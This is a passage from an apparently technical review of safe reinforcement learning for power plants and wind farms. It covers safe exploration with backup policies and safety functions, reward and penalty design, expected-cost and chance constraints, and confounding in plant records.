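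With a larger step limit that let the policy cut fuel by 0.1 at a time, the turbine could recover from the state in the first row of the table, with a worst reward of about −0.11, and the humming limit at f = 0.9 would rise from 0.73 to about 2.7. So the tight limit, which makes each decision look safer, is also why the turbine can't recover from that state. One option is an asymmetric limit, with small steps towards higher power and larger steps away from it. Another is to apply the tight limit only to the learned controller, so that a *backup controller*, a simple trusted controller that brings the plant back to a safe state, can move faster. Both cut power abruptly when they act.

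BurnSim exaggerates by letting the humming grow without limit above half fuel, whereas oscillations in real combustors level off. But this kind of trap only requires the oscillations to reach a damaging level before the fuel valve has moved far enough to prevent it.

### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

Hans and colleagues sort states by what can still happen from them, and BurnSim has clear examples of each class.

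- A *fatal* transition is one whose reward falls below the damage threshold, such as the fourth cut in the table.
- A *supercritical* state is one from which no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. The turbine at f = 0.9 and h = 2 is supercritical, although nothing has broken yet.
- A *critical* state still has a way out, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. At f = 0.85 and h = 0.98, cutting fuel at every step leads back to quiet running with a worst reward of −0.23. Keeping or raising fuel even once makes damage inevitable.
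- A *safe* state is neither critical nor supercritical. At f = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the policy can take any of the three actions and still recover afterwards.

Actions are classified under the same names, according to what they can lead to. A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states, and returns the plant from any critical state to a safe one in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition.

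Control theory calls the states that are not supercritical the *viability kernel*. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the states from which some control policy can avoid failure for all time, whatever disturbances occur. At high power in BurnSim, the kernel is far smaller than the set of states that are undamaged now. At f = 0.9, the reward stays above the damage threshold up to a humming of about 10.5, fourteen times the highest value from which escape is possible.

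### Exploring without damage

Random exploration will eventually try a fatal action. The method of Hans and colleagues requires that a safe policy exist and that exploration begin in a safe state. It combines a *safety function*, which estimates how badly an untried action could end, with a backup policy that returns the plant to a safe state.

The safety function predicts the lowest reward that will follow if the program takes action a in state s and then follows the backup policy. From each excursion, the program records the state, the action and the worst reward on the way back as an example. It then fits a quadratic formula in f and h to nearby examples. It permits an untried action only if the predicted worst reward is at least −1. At f = 0.85 and h = 0.98, the present reward is about 2.9 whether the program cuts fuel or keeps it. Accurate predictions of the worst reward would be −0.23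 for cutting fuel and −2.6 for keeping it, so the program would cut.

Many plants already have a controller that can serve as the backup policy. In BurnSim, the backup policy raises fuel if f is 0.4 or less and otherwise lowers it. This brings f down to 0.4, after which it alternates between 0.4 and 0.45, where humming always shrinks.

Where no such controller exists, the program has to learn the backup policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable for this, because a policy can earn a high sum of rewards and still pass through one that is fatal. The usual equation for Q, called the Bellman equation, adds up rewards:

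Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s', a') ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s', and the maximum is over the next action a'. Hans and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum:

Q_min(s, a) = min over s' of min[ r, max Q_min(s', a') ]

Q_min is the lowest reward that will ever follow an action, assuming each next state is the worst possible and each later action is the best available. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q_min avoids the deepest drop in reward without optimizing anything else, including power.

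The new equation does not have a unique solution, because it also holds if Q_min equals the same very low number everywhere. Siemens' *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*, a patent on the same work, deals with this problem by starting every value at plus infinity, so that the first round of calculation replaces them with actual rewards. Afterwards it sets the value of every action that does not occur in the data to minus infinity, so the backup policy can never choose those actions.

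Exploration then moves outward level by level:

1. The program follows the backup policy until the plant settles. All states on the way get level 0.
2. It goes to a state of the current level that still has an untried action and checks that action with the safety function.
3. If the prediction is acceptable, it takes the action. A new state that it reaches this way gets the next higher level.
4. It follows the backup policy back to familiar ground. New states on the way back keep the level of the state before them.
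5. When no permitted untried action remains at the current level, it moves on to the next.

The levels matter because the quadratic formula's predictions are only guesses outside the data. An action at the edge of the explored region requires extrapolating by a single step. If the program could move without limits, it might need a prediction for a state with no examples nearby.

### How well it worked

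Hans and colleagues ran two experiments, one with the simple controller as backup and one with a backup policy learned from a teacher's recorded run of 324 transitions. Neither experiment caused a reward below −1. The researchers then trained ordinary policies on the exploration data.

With the simple controller as backup, dynamic programming (calculating values directly from the recorded transitions) produced a policy with an average reward of 1.164. With the learned backup, the average was 1.132. Neural fitted Q-iteration reached the known optimum of 1.166 with either backup. Running steadily at half fuel gives an average reward of only 1.0, and higher fuel makes humming grow at every step, so the best policy has to raise fuel above 0.5 for a while and then lower it. The exploration had therefore covered enough critical states for a policy to learn to pass through them and come back.

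The learned backup policy made exploration more cautious in the second experiment. In many states the teacher's run contained only one action, often a poor one, which the policy copied. The policy reduced humming more slowly than the simple controller did, so its worst rewards were lower, and the safety function therefore ruled out actions that were in fact recoverable. A weak backup policy thus limits what a learner can explore, even if it never causes damage.

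Exploring safely also took a long time. Siemens reports about 52,000 steps for the first experiment and 98,000 for the second. At five minutes a step, they would take about six and eleven months of uninterrupted exploration, for a plant with two state variables and three actions. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the method also has to store large numbers of transitions.

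The first experiment rounded humming to the nearest 1/50 after every step to keep the search for routes between states manageable. This rounding changes the simulated turbine itself, and according to the patent text, engineers cannot do it with real problems.

Hans and colleagues named three matters they had not settled: noise, plants with many state variables, and errors in the safety function.

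Noise can make the definitions unusable, because an action counts as fatal if it has any chance of leading to damage. If disturbances follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, every action has a minute chance of doing so, and every state becomes supercritical. Measurement delay can also make a state look safer than it is. In the climb to high power described above, a humming reading two steps old would show 0.58 at f = 0.9, below the escape limit of 0.73, when the true value was 1.76.

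Errors in the safety function are the most serious of the three, since the method relies on it where data are scarcest. If the function is too optimistic, the controller can destroy a turbine, whereas too much caution only reduces exploration. García and Fernández give a related warning that their earlier method, which called for a teacher's help only when the learner had strayed a set distance from known states, may call for it too late.

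### What later work solved

The altered Bellman equation now has a sound replacement. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, connected the learning of such values to reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that calculates which states a system can be kept out of. Their remedy was a discount factor. If g(s) is the safety margin in state s, positive when the plant is within its limits, then for a plant without noise

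V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min[ g(s), max V(s') ]

where the maximum is over actions. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that this version has exactly one solution, which approaches the true worst margin as γ approaches 1. The choice of γ matters, though. With reward plus 1 as the margin, a γ of 0.9 correctly gives BurnSim's hopeless state at f = 0.9 and h = 2 a negative value. A γ of 0.5 gives it about +3, as if it were safe, because the damage is four steps away.

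To handle noise, researchers settled for a high probability of staying safe instead of certainty. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, trace this work to SafeOpt, an algorithm that puts a confidence interval around an unknown safety measure and tries a setting only if the lower end is acceptable. Later versions for plants that move from state to state also require a safe route to each new state and a safe route back, which the backup policy provides in BurnSim. Most of these versions use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that needs computation proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues use a simpler estimator that needs a constant amount of computation per measurement. In their tests, which included terrain data from Mars, it found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process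 method, without a safety violation.

However, they assume that the program already knows which state each action leads to. This is reasonable for a rover on a map, but on a turbine it would mean knowing in advance how fuel affects humming, which the exploration is supposed to find out.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its method, SOOPER, learns a model of the plant and estimates the model's uncertainty. It switches to a cautious backup policy whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost would exceed a safety budget. On a real remote-controlled race car, choosing actions 60 times a second, SOOPER earned roughly twice the backup policy's reward and stayed within the constraint throughout learning. But the constraint applies to average accumulated cost, so it does not rule out a single very bad moment. The car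 was also reset to a new starting state after each run. A turbine would need to learn without resets, which the paper lists as an open problem. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead handles uncertainty by requiring each plan to satisfy the constraints in every one of a set of plausible models. It also reports safe exploration on real robots.

Progress has been slower for systems with many state variables. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) prove safety only for a small region around a resting point, where a simple controller holds the plant. They then train a backup policy to reach that region from as far away as possible within the actuator limits. A state counts as recoverable if a simulated run of the backup policy from it reaches the region safely, so the method does not need to map the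 whole viability kernel. A simulated quadrotor with 10 state variables ran under this method without violating its safety constraints. The proof requires exact knowledge of the plant's equations and no noise, conditions that a combustor does not meet.

A rough model can be enough in easier cases. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), a real quadrotor learned to fly without crashing, although the safety calculation treated it as a point mass. The method compared new observations with the model and intervened earlier when the two did not match.

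Errors in the safety function remain the hardest problem. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that a learner can extend its safe region only if data from inside the region carry information about the plant outside it. That requires an assumption about smoothness, such as a known limit on how sharply the plant's response can change between neighbouring settings. The quadratic formula of Hans and colleagues implicitly contains such an assumption. Yang and colleagues also show that, even with a correct limit, exploration may stop short of the largest truly safe region.

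Neural networks introduce further error. In theory, Rao and colleagues' method keeps the plant safe at all times, but their neural-network version achieved "near-zero" violations in tests, which is a good result for a simulated robot. An engineer would also have to supply the smoothness bound before the first experiment on a real combustor, and measurements from the quiet side of the humming limit cannot confirm that the bound holds on the other side.

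## Writing the reward and setting limits on plant states

Action limits alone cannot keep a turbine's blade loads, temperature or noise within bounds, so engineers usually include these quantities in the reward as well. They can do this because they usually write the reward formula themselves. *WindGym* (Nilsen et al., 2026) describes a wind farm simulation package with several ready-made reward formulas, such as raw power or power relative to a baseline controller. Users can add penalty terms or write their own formula.

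An engineer can read the reward formula before training starts and work out which behavior it rewards. Another easy check is to score old plant records with it. If a week that operators remember for its alarms scores higher than a quiet one, the formula is probably wrong. But this only tests the formula on past operation, and a learned controller may take the plant to settings that the records do not contain.

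### How a known reward can be wrong

The simplest error is a missing term. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trains a wind farm controller with the reward

r = P_agent / P_baseline − 1

where P_agent is the farm's recent average power and P_baseline is the power of the same farm without wake steering. A policy that raises power by 3 percent earns 0.03 per step, whether the blade loads fall or double. That is acceptable in a study of sensor errors, but on a real farm it would treat blade life as free. Start-up stress is an equivalent omission for a gas turbine. If the reward counts only energy sold and fuel burned, shutting down for an hour of low demand looks profitable, because the formula ignores the damage from cooling and reheating the metal.

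A reward formula can also be right for only part of the operating range. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Optimization*, de Frutos, Marino and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a single wind turbine with a reward for power and a penalty for noise. Their power term suits winds below the turbine's rated speed, where capturing more power is always better. Above that speed the turbine has to shed power, so the term would need rewriting.

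The weights in a reward are harder to check than its terms, because they put unlike quantities on one scale. *Noise Steering* sets its weights by trial and error. It keeps the penalties on yaw and power changes just large enough to limit oscillation, since larger ones could make the controller too slow. *WFCRL* (2025), a set of simulated wind farms for testing learning methods, uses blade bending as a stand-in for structural load and scales the load penalty to about the size of the power reward. This gives the learner two signals of similar strength, but the scaling isn't based on what a blade costs.

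Many reward formulas also contain estimates of fatigue, because few plants can measure it directly. The usual substitute is the *damage-equivalent load*, the size of a regular repeated load that would cause as much fatigue as the irregular real one. A learner that maximises reward will tend to favour settings where the estimate is too low, because it gets the extra power there without the penalty.

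Damage that appears years later needs an estimate of this kind, because discounting gives it almost no weight in training unless the reward penalizes wear as it builds up. The penalty also has to rise with load as steeply as the damage does. Engineers commonly assume that fatigue damage grows with a power of the load, about the tenth power for fibreglass blades. Under that rule, 10 percent more load causes damage 2.6 times as fast, and 30 percent more load causes it almost 14 times as fast. A penalty proportional to the extra load would only triple between those two cases.

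### Limits as penalties

The most common way to express a limit on a plant quantity x is to subtract a penalty when x exceeds it:

r = r_task − w · max(0, x − x_max)

This is a *soft limit*, meaning that breaking it only reduces the reward. The weight w sets how much reward a violation takes away, and the policy will break the limit whenever doing so gains more reward than it loses.

*Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues, Technical University of Denmark, 2026) uses such a penalty to limit blade fatigue on three simulated turbines standing in line with the wind. Each turbine has its own learned controller, which can change the yaw by up to 2.5 degrees every 10 seconds, within 30 degrees either side of the wind. All three controllers receive the same reward, so the front turbine's controller can increase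 its reward by giving up some of that turbine's power to steer the wake away from the others.

A small neural network supplies the load figure. It estimates the damage-equivalent load of the bending moment at the blade root from the yaw angle and from wind speed and turbulence in four sectors of the rotor, averaged over ten minutes. The researchers trained it on detailed structural simulations of a 2.3-megawatt turbine. They then compared the highest load among the three turbines with the highest load under greedy control, in which every turbine faces the wind. If Δ is the increase and Δ_max the permitted increase, the reward is

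r_power = P_agent / P_baseline − 1

r_penalty = Δ_max − Δ if Δ > Δ_max, otherwise 0

r = max(r_power + r_penalty, −10)

Åstrand and colleagues trained controllers with permitted increases of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and others with no load limit.

How strict this penalty is depends on whether Δ is a fraction or a percentage, and the paper contains evidence for both readings. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and the load rises by 13 percent. If Δ is a fraction, the excess is 0.03, which a 3 percent gain in power would cancel. A policy would then be expected to break the limit whenever each extra percentage point of load adds more than 1 percent of the farm's baseline power. If Δ is a percentage, the excess is 3, and the farm would have to produce four times its baseline power to offset the penalty.

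The paper states the limit as a load ratio of at most 1 + Δ_max, which requires Δ to be a fraction, but the text defines Δ as a percentage increase. The floor of −10, which Åstrand and colleagues added so that very large penalties would not destabilise training, also makes sense only with percentages. With fractions, the load would have to reach about eleven times its baseline before the floor applied, whereas with percentages the floor applies about ten points above the limit. Δ is therefore probably a percentage, which makes the penalty almost prohibitive near the limit. Once the floor is reached, further load adds no penalty, so a policy 40 points over the limit would not lower its penalty by reducing the load slightly.

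In training, the penalty fell to zero after about 30,000 of 150,000 steps for the 20 and 30 percent limits, but it stayed active much longer for the 10 percent limit. The researchers then tested one set of controllers for each limit in 50 minutes of turbulence that was not used in training. All of them produced more power than greedy control. With the 20 and 30 percent controllers, the load on the two rear turbines increased less than with the controllers that had no limit. The 10 percent controllers produced more power than the 20 percent ones, but the load fluctuated around the limit and exceeded it.

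If Δ is a percentage, a profitable trade cannot explain this. Åstrand and colleagues suspect that these controllers had learned to operate close to the limit, where unfamiliar turbulence could push the load over it. The controllers could also hardly detect when this happened, because each one observes wind speed, wind direction and its own yaw angle, but not the load estimate that determines the penalty.

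The test covered a single stretch of turbulence, so it cannot show how often any of the limits would fail. The test also appears to rely on the same network that supplied the penalty. The ten-minute averaging can hide the effect of a yaw angle that swings back and forth. Åstrand and colleagues suggest checking the loads by counting the actual load cycles.

*Noise Steering* applies a penalty to something that a microphone can measure. Its six simulated turbines must keep the noise in a nearby area below 40 decibels, and the main part of its reward is

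r = P_farm / P_greedy − 0.15 · max(0, L − 40)

where L is the highest noise level in the area. Smaller terms penalise abrupt changes. One decibel too many therefore costs as much as losing 15 percent of greedy power. In a 14 m/s wind, greedy control produced about 28 megawatts and exceeded the limit by up to 4 decibels, which would score 0.4 at that peak. The learned controller produced about 25 megawatts within the limit, for a score of 0.89. Small violations can still pay, however. An action that gains 5 percent in power and goes 0.2 decibels over comes out 0.02 ahead.

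The researchers trained the policy in steady winds with a fast simulator, then tested it in changing, turbulent wind with a more detailed one.

| Control | Time above 40 dB | Power lost against greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 53.0% | none |
| Industry-standard noise reduction | 30.5% | 18.1% |
| *Noise Steering* | 8.3% | 7.4% |

The industry-standard method limits every turbine's power equally, at levels the researchers tuned in the fast simulator. The learned controller did better on both measures. Its main violation occurred when the wind rose to 14 m/s. Noise reached 41.0 decibels, and the violation ended after two control decisions, or six seconds. The more favorable figure of a 2 percent power loss comes from steady wind in the training simulator.

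Differences between the simulators hurt the policy's performance. In steady wind at 11 m/s, the detailed simulator gave noise levels up to 2.5 decibels lower than the fast one, so the policy was probably giving up power unnecessarily. At the highest wind speed, the policy exceeded the noise limit. The tests also used only one wind direction and ignored sound reflected from the ground.

A noise limit can reduce energy output much more for a turbine on its own. De Frutos and colleagues used a steeper penalty, which cancels the whole reward for power when noise exceeds the limit by 5 decibels. With a limit of 45 decibels, their turbine lost 22 percent of its yearly energy.

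### Limits on expected cost

With a penalty, an engineer has to guess the exchange rate that will produce acceptable behaviour. A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the engineer state the acceptable amount instead. It keeps a separate count of undesirable events, called the cost. For example, each minute above a temperature limit might cost 1. If R is the total reward of a run and C its total cost, the task is to

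maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average over runs and d is the budget.

Most methods turn this into a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle, using the Lagrangian

L = E[R] − λ · (E[C] − d)

The multiplier λ does the same job as a penalty weight, but the training program adjusts it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (E[C] − d))

where η is a small step size. With a budget of 10, an average cost of 30 and η = 0.01, each update raises λ by 0.2. If the cost later falls to 5, each update lowers λ by 0.05. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price for violating the constraint.

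The multiplier λ tends to oscillate during training. Its update adds up past excesses over the limit, much as the integral term of a PID controller does, while the policy takes many updates to respond. By the time the constrained quantity is back within its limit, λ has risen too far and the policy becomes overcautious. Then λ falls and the violations return. According to the textbook, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced the oscillation in 2020 by adding proportional and derivative terms to the update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents an update that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, though only in simulation.

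*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses another weakness, the use of a single penalty weight for all states, dangerous or harmless. A neural network can learn a separate weight for each state, but it may penalize safe states near a hazard too heavily, and it makes the oscillation worse unless the training method corrects for it. In a simulator, oscillation only adds computing time, but on a running plant every swing across the limit would be a real violation.

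The larger problem is that the constraint applies only to the average cost. Suppose 999 runs out of 1,000 have zero cost and one has a cost of 100. The average is 0.1, so the policy meets a limit of 1. A policy with a cost of 0.1 in every run has the same average, so the multiplier update is the same for both, even if 0.1 represents a moment of excess noise and 100 a wrecked turbine. Testing may not reveal the difference either, since a test of 100 runs has a 90 percent chance of missing the wreck, and a test of 1,000 runs still has a 37 percent chance.

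Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, show that a policy can stay within its cost budget on average and still far exceed it in its worst runs. They tested policies from five standard methods on simulated robots that have to steer around hazards, with 100 runs per policy and a cost budget of 25 per run. Only one policy, on one task, met the budget on average, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10 percent of runs averaged 139. Across all the policies, the cost of the worst tenth of runs ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

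On some tasks, Tetteh and Fleming found that tightening the constraints did not help. The robots stopped doing anything useful before their worst runs came within the budget, even with methods designed to control those runs. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, though, training with a lower budget was enough to make the two worst cases safe without losing much performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on how reliably a policy can produce runs that are both safe and productive. They studied robots, but the explanation also applies to plants. A stricter constraint cannot make a combustor reliably combine high power with low humming if no setting does so.

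A limit on total cost can similarly miss a short, dangerous peak. One degree above a temperature limit for 100 minutes adds up to the same cost as 100 degrees above it for one minute, but only the second may melt something. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore constrains the highest cost reached during a run instead of the sum.

### Limits on the probability of failure

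A *chance constraint* limits how often runs may go over the budget. In its usual form, given in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), each run's cost, with later costs discounted, must satisfy

P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the permitted probability of violation. With a budget of 1 and δ = 0.01, the policy with one disaster in 1,000 runs still passes. It fails if δ is 0.0001. The constraint counts violations but ignores their size, so a cost of 100 and a cost of a million are equivalent.

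An alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, called the conditional value at risk. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a policy that keeps the average cost of its worst fraction δ of runs within the budget also satisfies the chance constraint for that δ. The choice of fraction matters here too, since the worst 0.1 percent of runs in the example average 100, but the worst 10 percent average only 1.

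A chance constraint is easy to write as an expected cost, with a cost of 1 for any run that exceeds the budget and 0 for any other. Learning from this cost is difficult because it does not show which action caused a violation or how close a successful run came to one.

Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, instead penalized every time step in which the plant violated a limit. Their plant is a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor, cooled by molten salt, that must follow changes in grid demand. The learned controller chooses the power setpoint, and PID loops regulate the reactor power and the temperatures at the core. Nothing directly controls the second salt circuit. Its temperatures drift as power changes, which can fatigue the metal, so the researchers set a minimum temperature at one end of that circuit's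 heat exchanger and a maximum at the other.

They argue that the probability of ever leaving the safe region cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of being outside it at each step. That sum equals the expected number of steps in violation. If training keeps this number below δ for each limit, the chance constraint holds, usually with a margin. The multipliers start at zero and can only rise, which prevents the oscillation described above but also means that a multiplier that grows too large stays too large.

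Sun and colleagues compared this method with fixed penalty weights in 30 test runs.

| Penalty weight | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.49% |
| learned | 0.15% |

The jump between 0.1 and 0.3 shows how much can depend on a weight that somebody has to guess. The learned weights did only slightly better than a well-chosen fixed one, and 30 runs are few, but the method found good weights without manual tuning.

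However, the result does not confirm the probability guarantee. A run has 2,250 steps, so 0.15 percent of the time is about 3.4 steps per run, and the argument requires fewer than one. The share of time also does not show how many runs failed, because the roughly 100 steps in violation could all belong to one run or be spread over all 30. But the temperatures exceeded their limits only by tiny amounts.

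These tests used a simplified model because the full simulator takes days to compute one change of load. When Sun and colleagues moved a controller to the full simulator, they also capped how far it could change its command at each step. The controller followed demand well until a temperature neared its limit and the constraint began to influence the controller. Its commands then began to oscillate, and other parts of the plant became unstable. The researchers think the simplified model, fitted only to smooth load changes, did not capture the reactor's exponential response to abrupt ones.

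Even an exact chance constraint can encourage failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two actions. One has zero cost but always fails, and the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25 percent, the lowest-cost policy chooses each action with equal probability, so it deliberately fails in half of all cases. A turbine controller designed to save fuel could have the same incentive, because a tripped turbine burns no fuel. If the constraint allows trips in 1 percent of runs, the controller may minimise fuel use by deliberately tripping the turbine that often.

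Schmid and colleagues remove the incentive by counting only the cost of safe runs. In the small example, success then rises to 50 percent at the same cost per successful run. In a simulation of a delivery robot that had to succeed at least 60 percent of the time, successful deliveries cost 19.7 on average, compared with 21.8 under the standard method. However, failed runs may have higher costs. Schmid and colleagues consider the standard method reasonable where a violation is reversible, such as an office warming to 26 °C instead of 23 °C, but not where it means an aircraft crashes.

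### The case for soft limits

Soft limits make training easier. A policy starts with no information about where the limits are, and a penalty that grows with the excess gives it a direction in which to improve. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) found a related benefit. Training was more stable, especially early on, when they moved a policy towards the safe region in small improvements instead of forcing it there at once.

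Many plant limits are also matters of degree. Neighbours will not notice if the noise rises from 39.9 to 40.1 decibels for three seconds. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold and that they often work adequately. Penalties also have a practical advantage at wind farms, where a gust can raise the noise before any turbine has had time to turn. A rule against every excess would force the farm to run at low power all day in case of a gust.

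*Position* argues that convenience is not a sufficient reason to turn a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. No amount of extra power justifies overspeed in a gas turbine, so no weight in the reward formula can correctly trade one against the other. Training with a constraint instead of a penalty does not fully solve this, because a policy that satisfies the constraint on its training data may still violate it in new conditions, just as the 10 percent wind farm controllers exceeded a penalised limit in new turbulence.

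The expected-cost and chance constraints described here shape the policy during training, but they do not block a bad command afterwards. A limit that the plant must never cross must therefore also be enforced while the plant runs. A penalty is still useful, particularly if it starts some distance before the hard limit. For example, penalizing exhaust temperature from 20 degrees below the trip point helps train the policy to avoid trips, which wear the machine.

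## Setpoints, wind and other influences the controller cannot change

In a wind farm simulation by Åstrand and colleagues, the controllers with the strictest load limit exceeded it in turbulence that was absent from their training. Turbulence is an external driver, and a policy can handle every valve correctly and still fail because of such a driver. How it fails depends mostly on how well the plant measures the driver and how fast the driver changes.

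### Four kinds of external driver

A plant measures some outside influences accurately. A gas turbine's control system receives load demand as a number, and a policy can read it just as it reads the setpoint in the Industrial Benchmark. A good policy can still fail if the load changes before an action has taken effect or leaves the range covered in training. For example, a policy trained between 70 and 100 percent load has no basis for choosing a fuel split at 40 percent. In *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016) tested gas turbine policies in a learned model that held every environmental variable constant. In such a model, a policy gains nothing by preparing for a ramp in load.

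Other influences are measured, but poorly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* tested a policy on a row of three model turbines in a wind tunnel. The turbines had no individual wind direction readings, so the study used one reading for the whole row and subtracted it from each turbine's orientation to get its yaw angle. An error in that reading would corrupt all three yaw angles at once. The best yaw angle changes sign when the wind lines up with the row, so if the reading is a few degrees off, a good policy can push the wake onto the next turbine instead of past it. The study took the wind direction from the angle of a turntable, which is probably much more accurate than a vane behind a spinning rotor.

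The policy cannot observe fuel composition unless the plant has a gas analyser, and few instruments measure fouling directly. Two situations can then look identical but need different actions, as with the ignition aid that ran out of energy because its controller had no fuel information. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) give worn motors and build-up in pipes as similar examples, and note that such hidden conditions often look like noise or drift.

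Ageing and the seasons change a plant so slowly that any single hour looks normal. Outdoor temperature can vary greatly over the year, as it does at the ENEOS chemical plant in Japan, and a policy trained on records from January to March has no data on summer temperatures. An ageing machine may also reach a condition that appears in none of its records. The policy then gets gradually worse, with no event to prompt an engineer to retrain it.

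### Delays and changing conditions in the 2020 experiments

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured how much such difficulties hurt the performance of two leading methods of the time. The four simulated tasks were swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. Many policies failed completely when the researchers changed properties such as the pole's length or the friction in the joints after training.

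Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also delayed actions and observations by up to 20 time steps, and scores fell as the delay grew. Delaying the reward did less harm, and scores on most tasks dropped markedly only at around 100 steps. They explain that a learner can still credit a late reward to the action that earned it. Late observations are also worse for a plant because they continue to affect every decision after training.

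They then combined the difficulties. The mild combination delayed actions and observations by three steps and rewards by ten. It added some noise, varied the bodies slightly, and gave sensors a 1 percent chance of sticking or dropping out for one step. The scores below are for one of the two methods, out of a possible 1,000.

| Task | No added difficulty | Mild | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 |
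| Two-legged walking | 983 | 514 | 75 |
| Four-legged walking | 999 | 788 | 268 |
| Humanoid walking | 934 | 103 | 1 |

At the mild level, each difficulty on its own had left the score close to its best, so testing a controller against one disturbance at a time can give a much too favourable result. The four-legged body coped best. The researchers had seen something similar when they made policies repeat each action for several steps, and attributed it to that body's natural stability. This favours designs in which PID loops already hold the plant steady and the learned controller only adjusts their setpoints.

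Neither method was designed for these difficulties, so the scores are a 2020 baseline and do not measure what later methods can do.

### Records that point the wrong way

An unmeasured influence causes a different problem when a policy learns from plant records. Suppose a turbine burns poor fuel half the time and good fuel the other half, and its emissions depend on the fuel and one valve.

| Fuel | Valve closed | Valve open |
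|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60 | 50 |
| Good | 30 | 20 |

Opening the valve always lowers emissions by 10. The operators know which fuel they have. They open the valve 90 percent of the time on poor fuel, when emissions are a worry, and 10 percent of the time on good fuel. If nobody records the fuel, the averages in the records are

valve closed: 0.1 · 60 + 0.9 · 30 = 33

valve open: 0.9 · 50 + 0.1 · 20 = 47

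Opening the valve seems to raise emissions by 14 because most records with an open valve come from poor fuel. The learner attributes the fuel's effect to the valve, so it will keep the valve closed. It predicts emissions of 33, but actual emissions will be 45. The operators averaged 40, and leaving the valve open all the time would have given 35.

Fuel quality is a *confounder* here, an unrecorded influence on both the action and the result. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of information, because the recorded decisions drew on knowledge that the learner lacks. A turbine operator, for example, might have learned of a new gas supply by phone or heard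 a change in the sound of the combustor. A learner that experiments for itself does not face the problem in the same way, because its actions can depend only on what it observes. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this is the standard theoretical view of a learner that can intervene.

More records of the same kind would give the same 33 and 47, only more precisely. The usual check, predicting records that the learner has not seen, does not reveal the error either, because 47 is the correct average prediction for an open valve while the operators keep their habits. It becomes wrong when a new policy changes those habits. The statistician George Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, warned that a regression on routinely collected data may predict future values well and still be totally misleading about causes. Estimates of how well a new policy would perform are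 biased too, as *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) explains, so an evaluation on the same records would also give 33.

The best remedy is to record the fuel. Comparing open and closed valves separately then gives the correct difference of −10 for each fuel. This requires records of both valve positions on both fuels. If the operators had always opened the valve on poor fuel, there would be no closed-valve records on that fuel to compare with.

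Another remedy is to set a small share of the valve positions at random. In those records, the average is 45 with the valve closed and 35 with it open, because the random positions don't depend on the fuel. In this example the experiment would not change the overall average, which is 40 for both random positions and the operators' choices. On a real turbine, engineers would have to exclude positions that might cause damage.

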